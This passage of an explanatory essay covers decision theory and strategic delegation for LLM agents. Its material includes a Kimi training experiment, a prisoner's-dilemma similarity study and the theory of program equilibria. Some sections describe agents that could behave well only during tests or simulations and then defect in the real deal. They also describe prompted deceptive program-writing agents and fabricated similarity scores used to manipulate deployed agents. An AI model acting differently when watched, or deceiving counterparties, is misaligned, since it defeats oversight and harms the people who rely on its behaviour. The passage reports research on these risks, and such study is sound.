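Kimi learned to defect, as expected, and its opinions about decision theory changed too. Over 1,000 samples, the trained Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 moved the other way. On balance, Kimi switched to CDT on about 32% of the questions where it had sided with EDT alone.

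Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were abstract, and three were stag hunts, games in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others also cooperate. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so training had not simply erased its ability to identify what the theories recommend.

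One reader of the results suggested that FDT may recommend defecting in a training set-up like this one. Kimi might then have moved towards CDT because CDT offers the most familiar argument for defecting. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but the practical result would be similar, since the way an agent learned to set prices at an imaginary fair would still have changed its view of predictors.

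The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They designed the training to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they think commercial models are very unlikely to train on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In ordinary tasks with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, and developers may be able to override it by training for the attitudes they want. But developers may also do far more multi-agent training than this experiment did. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

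### What models do when told they are similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measured models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model made each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it included a similarity score, the models' choices differed widely.

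| Model | Choices as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defected at 0%, always cooperated from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | defected at every score, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | mixed both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rose |

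If the pump maker's agent treated the cost data as these models treated the game, whether it disclosed the data would depend on which model it used. Given a score of 100%, Gemini 3 Flash would disclose the data and GPT 5.4 mini would withhold it, even though both had the same instruction to make as much profit as possible.

Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the players' written reasoning. All the players weighed their own payoff heavily, and few mentioned the two players' joint welfare. Superrational reasoning, as in the cost-data example, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of transcripts. So the models seem to have cooperated mainly because they expected it to increase their own payoff. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it couldn't influence, which is the causal argument for defecting.

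The cooperative models did not apply evidential reasoning carefully, though. In some runs, the prompt said the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence about how anyone plays a prisoner's dilemma. EDT gives no reason to cooperate based on such a score, but Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, yet when it was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

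Models were also poor judges of how similar they were to one another. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found little agreement. When the models were told these low similarity scores, they defected almost every time. But when they read one another's answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity themselves, they gave high scores and cooperated much more.

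This weakness could cost a principal money. A supplier could invent a similarity score of 95%, wait for the pump maker's agent to disclose its costs, and withhold its own. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents in this way. An agent that accepts such a score is applying a defensible decision theory to bad evidence, and the principal would surely want that error corrected whatever she thought of EDT.

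### Stated theory and actual choices

A model that names FDT as the correct theory should take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Claude Fable 5 did not always do so. In one informal set of tests, it took two boxes under the default wording. It took one box when the prompt told it to think about its own position and ignore the consensus among philosophers, who lean towards two boxes. Under the default wording, it may have been reporting what experts believe. If so, neither its answer nor its stated preference for FDT is much evidence of what it would do with a principal's money.

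Small changes of wording also affected Kimi. When the question was whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the original model answered yes in none of 20 attempts, and the trained model answered yes in 18. When the question was whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, both versions answered no all 20 times. LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating, and the trained Kimi seemed to reason its way to agreeing with them when the question named the site.

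In the similarity study, some models cooperated much less when the prompt gave a measure of difference instead of similarity, though the two carry the same information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

A change in the prizes can be mistaken for a change in framing. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), whose title also covers a puzzle about probability, describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026. All seven took one box in the standard problem. When the tester reduced the million-dollar prize to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor with 99% accuracy:

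EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99

EU(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

Grok 4 reached about the same figures but stayed with one box, which the tester considered more principled. However, with these prizes, EDT and FDT recommend one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At the accuracy Grok assumed, both theories recommend two boxes, so DeepSeek's switch fits them and Grok's answer does not.

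The tester also gave the models the smoking lesion problem. Six chose to smoke and one declined to answer. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking, but this pattern doesn't rule out EDT. Many defenders of EDT argue that the urge to smoke already reveals the lesion, so smoking provides no further evidence of it. The results also come from single conversations with few repeats, in which the models had already discussed Newcomb's problem.

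Even a fully consistent evidential reasoner can be hard to recognise from its choices. Take the game used to train Kimi, and suppose a model has no idea how often it cooperates, so that it considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its own cooperation then raises the chance that its copy cooperates to 2/3, and its own defection lowers that chance to 1/3:

EU(cooperate) = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

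EU(defect) = 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

EDT recommends defecting, just as CDT does. Someone who watched only the choice could not tell which theory the model had used.

### Why stronger models might dislike CDT

Training text is an obvious possible explanation for these preferences. Many of the online arguments for one-boxing come from LessWrong and related communities, and a developer whose data contained more of this writing might produce models that both understand decision theory better and prefer FDT. The preference could then spread when other companies train on those models' outputs. Nobody seems to have tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without such text. The suggestion that human raters reward one-boxing because it sounds more thoughtful also seems to be untested.

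Better reasoning has somewhat more support as an explanation for agreement with EDT. Anthropic found that more reasoning brings more agreement with EDT, and only the amount of reasoning varied, so the training text stayed constant. But a model that reasons for longer also has more chance to recognise a test and work out what answer the tester expects. When the benchmark's developers checked the newest models at different levels of effort, the results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

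Oesterheld and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that all models lean towards EDT equally and stronger ones are just better at working out which answer it favours. If so, general skill should not help predict a model's attitude on a scenario once its understanding of that scenario is taken into account. They found that general skill still helped, which counts against this explanation but doesn't identify a better one.

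Multi-agent training is the only candidate explanation that anyone has tested by changing a model's training and then measuring its opinions. In the Kimi experiment, competitive multi-agent training moved the model towards CDT, so it can't explain why stronger models move away from CDT. One of DTBench's developers takes that trend as a sign that AI companies don't yet do much competitive training. Rewarding a team of copies for its joint result could move models away from CDT, and companies have a commercial reason to want agents that work well together. If a developer switched from competitive to team rewards, the pump maker's agent might start sharing cost data it used to withhold, even if its instructions stayed the same.

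## Choosing an agent for its power to commit

A principal who knows that models differ in how they treat promises and predictions can choose an agent that treats them as she wants. Sometimes the best choice is an agent that will later do things she would not do herself, because other people behave differently when they expect it to do them. Economists call this *strategic delegation*, and they worked out most of the theory for managers, lawyers and insurers long before negotiating programs were available.

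### Schelling's house buyer

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so she won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a *commitment*, a restriction on future choice, and it is credible because the seller has reason to believe it will hold.

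A principal can use an agent to commit itself, as the bet does, in two ways. The principal can give the agent visible instructions that are hard to change. For example, a board might authorise its buyer to pay at most $16,000, then not meet again for months. Or the principal can hand the matter to an agent with different incentives. A motorist who threatens to sue over a small accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

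*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980; first edition 1960) adds that a rational player may benefit from selecting "irrational partners or agents". Extortionists employ sadists because victims might doubt that a milder person would carry out the threat. The book also gives a numerical example in which Column moves first and Row responds. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
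|---|---|---|
| Row answers i | 5, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row answers ii | 0, 4 | 1, 5 |

Row's best answer to I is i, and her best answer to II is ii. Column expects this and plays II, which leaves Row with 1. Now suppose Row irrevocably gives her move to an agent whose pay is always higher for i than for ii. Column can then get 3 by playing I or 2 by playing II, so he plays I and Row gets 5. Even if she pays the agent 2, she keeps 3. If Column played II anyway, the agent would answer i and Row would get nothing, but she gains because Column foresees that answer and avoids it.

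### A manager paid to overproduce

John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to companies whose owners hire managers. The usual setting is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs at the same time. Let the outputs be q₁ and q₂, and let each unit sell for 10 − q₁ − q₂ more than it costs to make:

Profit of firm 1 = (10 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

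Firm 1's best output is (10 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is (10 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each firm makes 3.33 units and earns 11.1.

Firm 1 could do better if it were committed to making 5 units. Firm 2's best reply would be 2.5, and firm 1 would earn 12.5 and firm 2 would earn 6.25. But the owner of firm 1 can't get this result just by announcing an output of 5. If firm 2 believed her and made only 2.5, she would earn more by cutting back to 3.75, for a profit of 14.1. Firm 2 can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

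The owner can solve this problem by hiring a manager. She publicly ties his pay to profit plus a bonus *s* for each unit sold, so he maximises (10 − q₁ − q₂ + s) × q₁. His best output is (10 + s − q₂)/2. With a bonus of 2.5, his best output is 5 units when firm 2 makes 2.5, so he has no reason to cut back.

The other owner can hire such a manager too. In equilibrium, each owner sets the bonus that is best for her firm given the other's bonus. Both bonuses are then 2, and each manager makes 4 units. This agrees with the general formula for this case in Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*.

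| Who pays a sales bonus | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| neither owner | 3.33 and 3.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| the first owner only | 5 and 2.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| both owners | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |

Both owners would be better off if neither paid a bonus. But if only one stopped, her profit would fall from 8 to 7.1. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over which managers to hire, and their customers benefit from the lower prices.

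A less aggressive agent is sometimes the better choice. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) finds that this is so when firms with differentiated products compete on price. A firm then benefits if its rival expects it to charge a high price, because the rival's best reply is to charge more too. Owners therefore want managers who compete less aggressively than they would themselves. Sklivas (1987) likewise finds that price competition through managers is closer to collusion.

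### What the other side has to know

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game the principals play through agents. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

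In the duopoly, one Pareto optimal outcome is for each firm to make 2.5 units and earn 12.5. Polo and Tedeschi's analysis shows how contracts could support it. Suppose firm 2's contract makes its manager match firm 1's output. The owner of firm 1 then effectively chooses one output q for both firms and earns (10 − 2q) × q, which is highest when q is 2.5. She has no reason to want a more aggressive manager. A plain sales bonus can't produce this matching, but a contract that also depends on the rival's profit can.

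Polo and Tedeschi extend the theorem to every outcome that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself, including wasteful ones. So the theory rules out very little when contracts are public and flexible. Two principals who both want to cooperate still have to settle on the same outcome.

If contracts are secret, commitment may disappear entirely. Suppose firm 2 hears that firm 1's manager gets a sales bonus but can't verify it. If firm 2 makes 2.5 units, the owner of firm 1 would want to secretly drop the bonus and have her manager make 3.75. Firm 2 expects this, so both firms return to making 3.33 units. An owner who can secretly renegotiate a public contract has much the same problem.

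In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) showed that secret contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal wrote only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also serve as commitments.

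In a common intermediate case, the counterparty can see that someone has hired an agent but can't see the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) studies this case with a simple bargain. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who bargains in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder can instead hire an agent on either a tough contract, which rewards refusing $1 and accepting $5, or a weak one, which rewards accepting either offer.

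A proposer who offers $1 keeps $5 if the agent is weak and gets nothing if the agent is tough, while offering $5 leaves him $1 either way. He should therefore offer $5 if he thinks the agent is more than 80% likely to be tough. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should think so, because hiring takes money and effort, and no responder would pay a weak agent to accept $1 that she could have accepted herself for free. If the agent costs $1 in total, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1.

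They prove a general version for games in which only one side can hire an agent, hiring is cheap enough, and nobody renegotiates the contract. The original game must also have an equilibrium that is better for the principal and in which the counterparty acts rationally at every step. The result relies on a refined definition of equilibrium, under which people treat a surprising hire as deliberate instead of as a mistake.

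### What happened when people tried it

In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) had 72 students act as owners and managers in a duopoly like the one above. Contracts were public, and theory predicted that every owner would pay the sales bonus. Owners chose it in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the game.

They seem to have been right. In theory, a manager without a bonus should cut output to 16 units when facing an aggressive rival, but such managers produced between 20 and 23 on average. With fixed opponents, an owner who alone paid the bonus earned about 293 points, well below the predicted 450 and also below the 400 that theory gave each owner if neither paid it. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers disliked falling behind and punished the aggressive firm, even at a cost to themselves. A visible commitment doesn't help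 much against a counterparty who refuses to give way.

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, found more support for the theory. Their 180 participants played as principals and agents, and each principal chose a weight λ for her agent's pay:

Agent's pay = λ × own principal's earnings + (1 − λ) × other principal's earnings

At λ = 1 the agent cares only about his own principal's earnings, and above 1 he gains when the other principal loses. In a game like output competition, the theory predicted that principals would choose a λ of 1.4, and they chose 1.38 on average. In a game like price competition, it predicted that they would choose a cooperative agent, with a λ of 0.6, but they chose 1.19. Agents in that game already cooperated more than the theory predicted, so their principals had little reason to make them more cooperative.

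Field evidence also suggests that visibility matters. Bloomfield studied a rule that required public firms to publish details of executive pay. Large firms that compete on output responded by tying pay to revenue, while smaller firms and firms that compete on price did not.

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegates in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share. Responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's proposer would instead have expected a hired agent to be less willing to accept one.

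Research on programmed and AI delegates shows that delegation and instructions change behaviour, but provides less evidence on whether counterparties respond to the choice of agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent. The review attributes this to commitment, since someone who has set up a program can't react in anger halfway through the game. Yet in one set of experiments, most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves.

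With language models, a prompt can take the place of the manager's pay contract. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Phelps and Russell told models to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish. The instructions changed how much the models gave away and how they responded to a partner's moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation also varied by developer and model generation.

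*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how well LLM agents bargain for firms in procurement. Because it holds the agent's objective fixed, it does not measure what a firm could gain by giving its agent an objective different from the firm's own. To test Schelling's idea directly, researchers would tell counterparties which model or prompt they were facing and see whether they made better offers to some than to others.

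### The agent a causal reasoner would build

In the duopoly, the manager is as good a causal reasoner as the owner and differs only in pay. But a principal can also want an agent that reasons differently.

Suppose the manager of the pump maker from earlier follows CDT herself. On Monday she chooses an agent. On Wednesday the supplier studies that agent, predicts whether it will pay the unenforceable bonus of $5,000, and decides whether to rush the motors. The motors arrive on Friday. With the earlier figures, an agent that would pay is worth $40,500 and an agent that would keep the money is worth $5,000. The manager's choice on Monday is one of the causes of the supplier's prediction, so CDT recommends choosing the agent that would pay. On Friday, however, CDT would recommend that the agent keep the money. The manager therefore wants an agent that does not follow CDT on Friday.

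Now suppose the supplier made its prediction a week before she chose, by studying the company's past behaviour, and will not revise it. Let p be the chance that it predicted payment:

EU(choose an agent that pays) = p × (50 − 5) = 45p

EU(choose an agent that keeps the money) = 50p

Nothing she does on Monday changes p, so the agent that keeps the money is better. Overall, she wants an agent that honours predictions made after she chose it and ignores earlier ones. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* describes such an agent facing Newcomb's problem. It takes one box if the predictor examined the agent itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined only its CDT maker and worked out what that maker would build.

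The same reasoning applies to the cost data. If the supplier already has its agent, the pump maker's choice on Monday doesn't affect what that agent does, even if the two agents are exact copies. The manager therefore wants her agent to withhold the data, unless the supplier's agent can inspect or predict her agent. Updateless CDT gave the same recommendation.

Soares and Fallenstein consider the cut-off date a defect. They imagine a CDT agent that will soon be copied and play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends rewriting the agent so that it will cooperate, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying, each copy rejects the same change. The agent's goals are the same at both times, and only the date has changed. They also point out that anyone with the agent's original code can create problems that began before the rewrite, and the new agent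 is still vulnerable to these.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the date matters because Monday's choice can't affect last week's prediction. But a manager who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would treat choosing an agent that pays as evidence that the supplier predicted payment, if last week's predictor was good at anticipating which agent she would choose. She may therefore want an agent that pays even when the prediction was made before she chose it. Two managers who both want profit and understand the value of commitment could order different agents, so the dispute between the theories remains when the decision moves from the agent's act to the principal's choice of agent.

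It also doesn't settle which act is rational on Friday. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* contains the view that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to resolve the dispute by treating FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. On either view, the manager can order an agent that pays and still think it rational to keep the money.

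The manager could also get that behaviour by changing the agent's goals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that if he had to design an agent to succeed in a world like ours, it would follow CDT but care what happens to others. Similarly, a CDT agent that counts a broken offer as a loss of 6 will pay a bonus of 5. But it will also pay when the supplier's prediction came before the choice of agent, and it will not pay a bonus of 7. The two designs behave alike in the original deal but differ in others, so the manager would need to know which one she was getting.

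### The user who took the default

A principal who would have chosen an agent that pays what it promises may not intend her agent to pay. Suppose a user has never compared assistants and uses the one that came with her phone. It offers a stranger $20 extra to hold a second-hand table he is selling until Saturday, and he turns away another buyer. On Saturday the table is still there and nothing forces her to pay the $20. Even if she would have chosen an assistant that pays in this situation, she never made that choice, and she may not intend this one to pay.

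The user's decision to use the assistant is very weak evidence of what she wanted. Koçkesen and Ok could infer a principal's wishes from hiring because it took money and deliberation. This user didn't pay or deliberate, and she probably doesn't know how the model treats promises. If the seller trusted the assistant, he may have done so because other copies of the same model had paid him before. That trust would come mostly from the developer's choices rather than hers.

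It is also hard to say what she would have chosen. If sellers could see her choice, a purely self-interested user would pick an assistant that pays, since sellers would then hold tables for her. If they couldn't, she would do better with one that appears reliable and then keeps the $20, just as the owner in the duopoly would like to drop the bonus secretly. Her choice therefore depends on what sellers can see as well as on what she wants. The assistant can't rely on theory to predict it either, because most of the owners in Huck and colleagues' study declined the contract that theory predicted they would choose.

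Deliberately choosing an agent is not quite the same as intending each of its acts. The owner who hires a manager to make 5 units wants her rival to expect 5, but when production starts she would still prefer him to make 3.75. She has accepted the extra output because expecting it leads the rival to produce less. It is reasonable to hold her to that, because she knew how the manager would behave, had other options, and chose him for the effect on her rival. The user with the default assistant meets none of these conditions.

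She may well want the seller to get his $20 anyway, because she thinks people should keep their word, but that reason would apply whichever assistant she had. If the assistant asked her during set-up whether it should keep offers that no one can enforce, she would be making a real choice, which she didn't do by using the default.

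## Counterparties that can predict or inspect the agent

A seller relies on past behaviour when he holds a table for an assistant because other copies of it have always paid him. Other counterparties may be able to question a copy of the agent, read its instructions or code, or check a proof of which program is running. What a counterparty can learn affects how much a principal gains from an agent that keeps its promises and how much she loses when its plans are visible.

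### What each kind of access reveals

Past behaviour shows roughly how often an agent does something in familiar situations. An agent that pays bonuses only 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of paying twenty out of twenty. Such a record is also weak evidence of how the agent will act when bonuses are much larger, or after its developer updates the model.

A counterparty with a copy of the agent can test it in situations that have never come up. The supplier could open an account with the model that the pump maker uses, describe the rush order, and see whether the model pays the bonus. But this copy would lack the pump maker's hidden prompt (the standing instructions that only its own agent receives) and private context, such as emails about how urgently it needs the motors. One extra line in the prompt could reverse the result. A model's output is also partly random, so the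 supplier would need many runs just to estimate how often the copy pays. And an agent that recognises tests can behave well only during them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that testing deters bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell test inputs from real ones.

Readable instructions or code can reveal rules for situations that nobody has tested. In the podcast episode *49* (Filan, 2026), the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld said that a charity could publish the code that manages its donations or say nothing about how that code works. With a language model, though, the published text may be only a prompt, and its effect depends on a neural network that is much harder to read. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, also warn that the other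 party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

A counterparty that is shown an agent's code needs evidence that the agent is actually running it. Some processors can provide this by signing a statement that identifies the program they have loaded, which the counterparty can compare with the published version. This establishes which program is running but not what it will do. A mathematical proof about the program's behaviour would be stronger, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such proofs may be impossible for a large neural network. A verified agent can also receive private information later that changes its choice.

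Access to the other side's agent can be too weak to matter. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each principal can change what its agent will do in the deal without changing anything the other side observes, and neither principal picks its agent at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. For example, if the pump maker and the supplier can see only that both agents run on the same model, either company can secretly add "withhold the cost data" to its agent's prompt. Both have a reason to do so, and they earn $10,000 each instead of $30,000. The result concerns what principals gain by switching agents, so it doesn't refute the evidential argument that one copy's choice can be evidence about another's.

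### Predicting the act or only the odds

An agent's private randomness can make a perfect copy of it much less useful. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each, but Bobble may have instructed it to steal everything. Without a way to check, she declines. If she can pay $7,000 for a simulation that reveals exactly what the assistant will do, there is a cooperative equilibrium in which she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking, while Bobble instructs it to steal 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

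In Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, the simulation reveals only the probability that the agent cooperates. Alice considers lending money through a robot that belongs to Bob. She gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it steals. Let p be the chance that it cooperates. In thousands of dollars:

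EU(trust) = 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

Alice's expected payoff from trusting the robot is positive when p exceeds 83.3%. If she has already paid for a simulation, she will trust any robot above that level, so Bob has a reason to lower p from 100% to just over 83%. But trusting such a robot earns her almost nothing, less than the simulation cost. She foresees this and walks away, as she would if simulation were impossible.

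Simulation helps again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can use a safer arrangement that earns her $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her $25,000 if it steals. She then prefers full trust only when p is above about 88%. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep p at that level. A principal whose agent acts partly at random may therefore win trust more easily from counterparties who can start with a small order.

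### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each principal submits a program, and each program receives the other's text as input and then chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither principal could earn more by submitting a different program. In the cost-data example, both companies earn $30,000 if both agents disclose and $10,000 if both withhold. If only one withholds, its company earns $40,000 and the other earns nothing.

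Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyses a program that discloses if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise withholds. If the supplier submits this program, the pump maker earns 30 by submitting it too. If the pump maker submits any other program, the supplier's program withholds and the pump maker earns at most 10. CDT therefore recommends submitting the same program. This requires no evidential reasoning, because the supplier's program reads the pump maker's program and responds to it.

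Tennenholtz also proves that similar programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could guarantee itself. This resembles the result for public contracts between principals and their agents. But with the identical-text program, as Oesterheld notes, a stray space would make two otherwise identical programs withhold from each other, so the companies would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

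Another program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its counterparty will disclose to it. It discloses if it finds one and withholds otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program. The outcome is less obvious when it meets a copy of itself, because each copy discloses only if it can prove that the other will, and it might seem that neither search could succeed.

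Both copies disclose if the maximum length is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies disclose. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and disclose, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove that both copies disclose. Both copies find that proof and disclose.

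Two principals who both want to cooperate can get very different results depending on what their programs do when they can't prove how the other will act. Duclaux and colleagues considered a trusting version of the program that discloses unless it can prove that the other program will withhold. Swapping "disclose" and "withhold" everywhere turns the cautious program into the trusting one and vice versa, so the two must act in opposite ways when they meet. Nobody can exploit the cautious program, so it must be the one that withholds. Its principal earns 40 and the trusting program's principal earns nothing.

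### Programs that run each other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that doesn't rely on exact matches of source code or on formal proofs. With a small probability, it discloses without examining the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and takes the same action. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

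If both companies use this program, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a chance e of ending the chain by disclosing. When e is 5%, the chain averages 19 simulations. The last program in the chain discloses and the earlier ones copy it, so both real programs always disclose.

Now suppose the supplier uses this program and the pump maker must choose what to submit:

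EU(always disclose) = 30

EU(always withhold) = 40e + 10(1 − e) = 10 + 30e

Disclosing is better when e is below 2/3. When e is 5%, disclosing earns 30 and withholding earns 11.5. When e is 80%, withholding earns 34. Disclosing only some of the time never earns more than the better of these two options, because expected profit changes linearly with how often the agent discloses.

Switching from withholding to disclosing raises the chance that the supplier's agent discloses by 1 − e, and the switch is worthwhile if that increase is more than 1/3. In the earlier case of two copies, EDT recommended disclosing only if the increase met the same threshold. Here the supplier's program runs the pump maker's program, so the switch causes the increase, and CDT also recommends disclosing when the increase is more than 1/3.

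Small differences in text don't affect Oesterheld's program, and it can run a neural network that no one can interpret. Its unconditional disclosures cost little when e is small. With e at 5%, a company using the program against an agent that always withholds earns 9.5 instead of 10. A more serious weakness is that the other agent might recognise the simulation, disclose in it, and then withhold in the real deal, which would earn that agent's principal 40.

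The program also needs changes when there are more than two parties. If each program simulates two others, every simulation can start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which limits the depth of the simulations. Their programs can then support every achievable outcome, including averages over several, that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself. They prove that without shared randomness, programs that work by simulation can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can.

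### Tests with language models

Language models are particularly good at reading code, which makes program games more practical than they were in 2004. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' policies. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and models carry out.

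In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

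In the cost-data example, 88% accuracy would be enough for disclosing to earn the pump maker more on average than withholding. Suppose the supplier's agent discloses when it predicts that the pump maker's agent will, and withholds otherwise. If its predictions are right 88% of the time, whichever the pump maker's agent does, disclosing earns the pump maker an average of 26.4 and withholding earns 13.6. But a model may do worse than its benchmark score suggests if a principal deliberately writes misleading code.

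Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds of revision, the agents could see their opponents' previous code and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not earn much more than them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and relied less on reading the other program's code and more on the history of play. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about one-off deals, where there is no history. It is also weaker evidence about current models, which have improved a great deal since 2025.

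Duclaux and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with eight hand-written programs instead of language models. They varied transparency, which is how much each program learned about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). They also varied how confident each program had to be before cooperating. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached it. When programs required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency. If language models behave similarly, a small increase in transparency might not benefit a principal unless it crosses such a threshold.

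### When being readable costs the principal

Suppose Celine, who sold the folding bike for $65, had told her agent that she would rather sell it for $50 or more than keep it. A buyer with a copy of the agent, including its instructions, could test offers on the copy before making a real one. Knowing that it accepts $75, he tries $38, which it refuses, then $57, which it accepts. By halving the range each time, he finds the lowest acceptable whole-dollar price in at most seven tests. He then offers $50 and refuses to go higher, and Celine gets $15 less than she did in the original sale.

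The real agent never learns about the rehearsals, and the buyer can restart the copy after every mistake. He could also test which complaints about the bike's condition lower the price most. An ordinary account with the same model might be enough for that, even though it wouldn't reveal Celine's $50. Keeping her instructions private might therefore not prevent this testing, because she can't stop other people from using the model.

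Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the option to simulate never benefits the simulated player. Haggling over a bike is not quite zero-sum, because both sides lose if the deal fails. But once a sale is certain, Celine loses every dollar the buyer saves.

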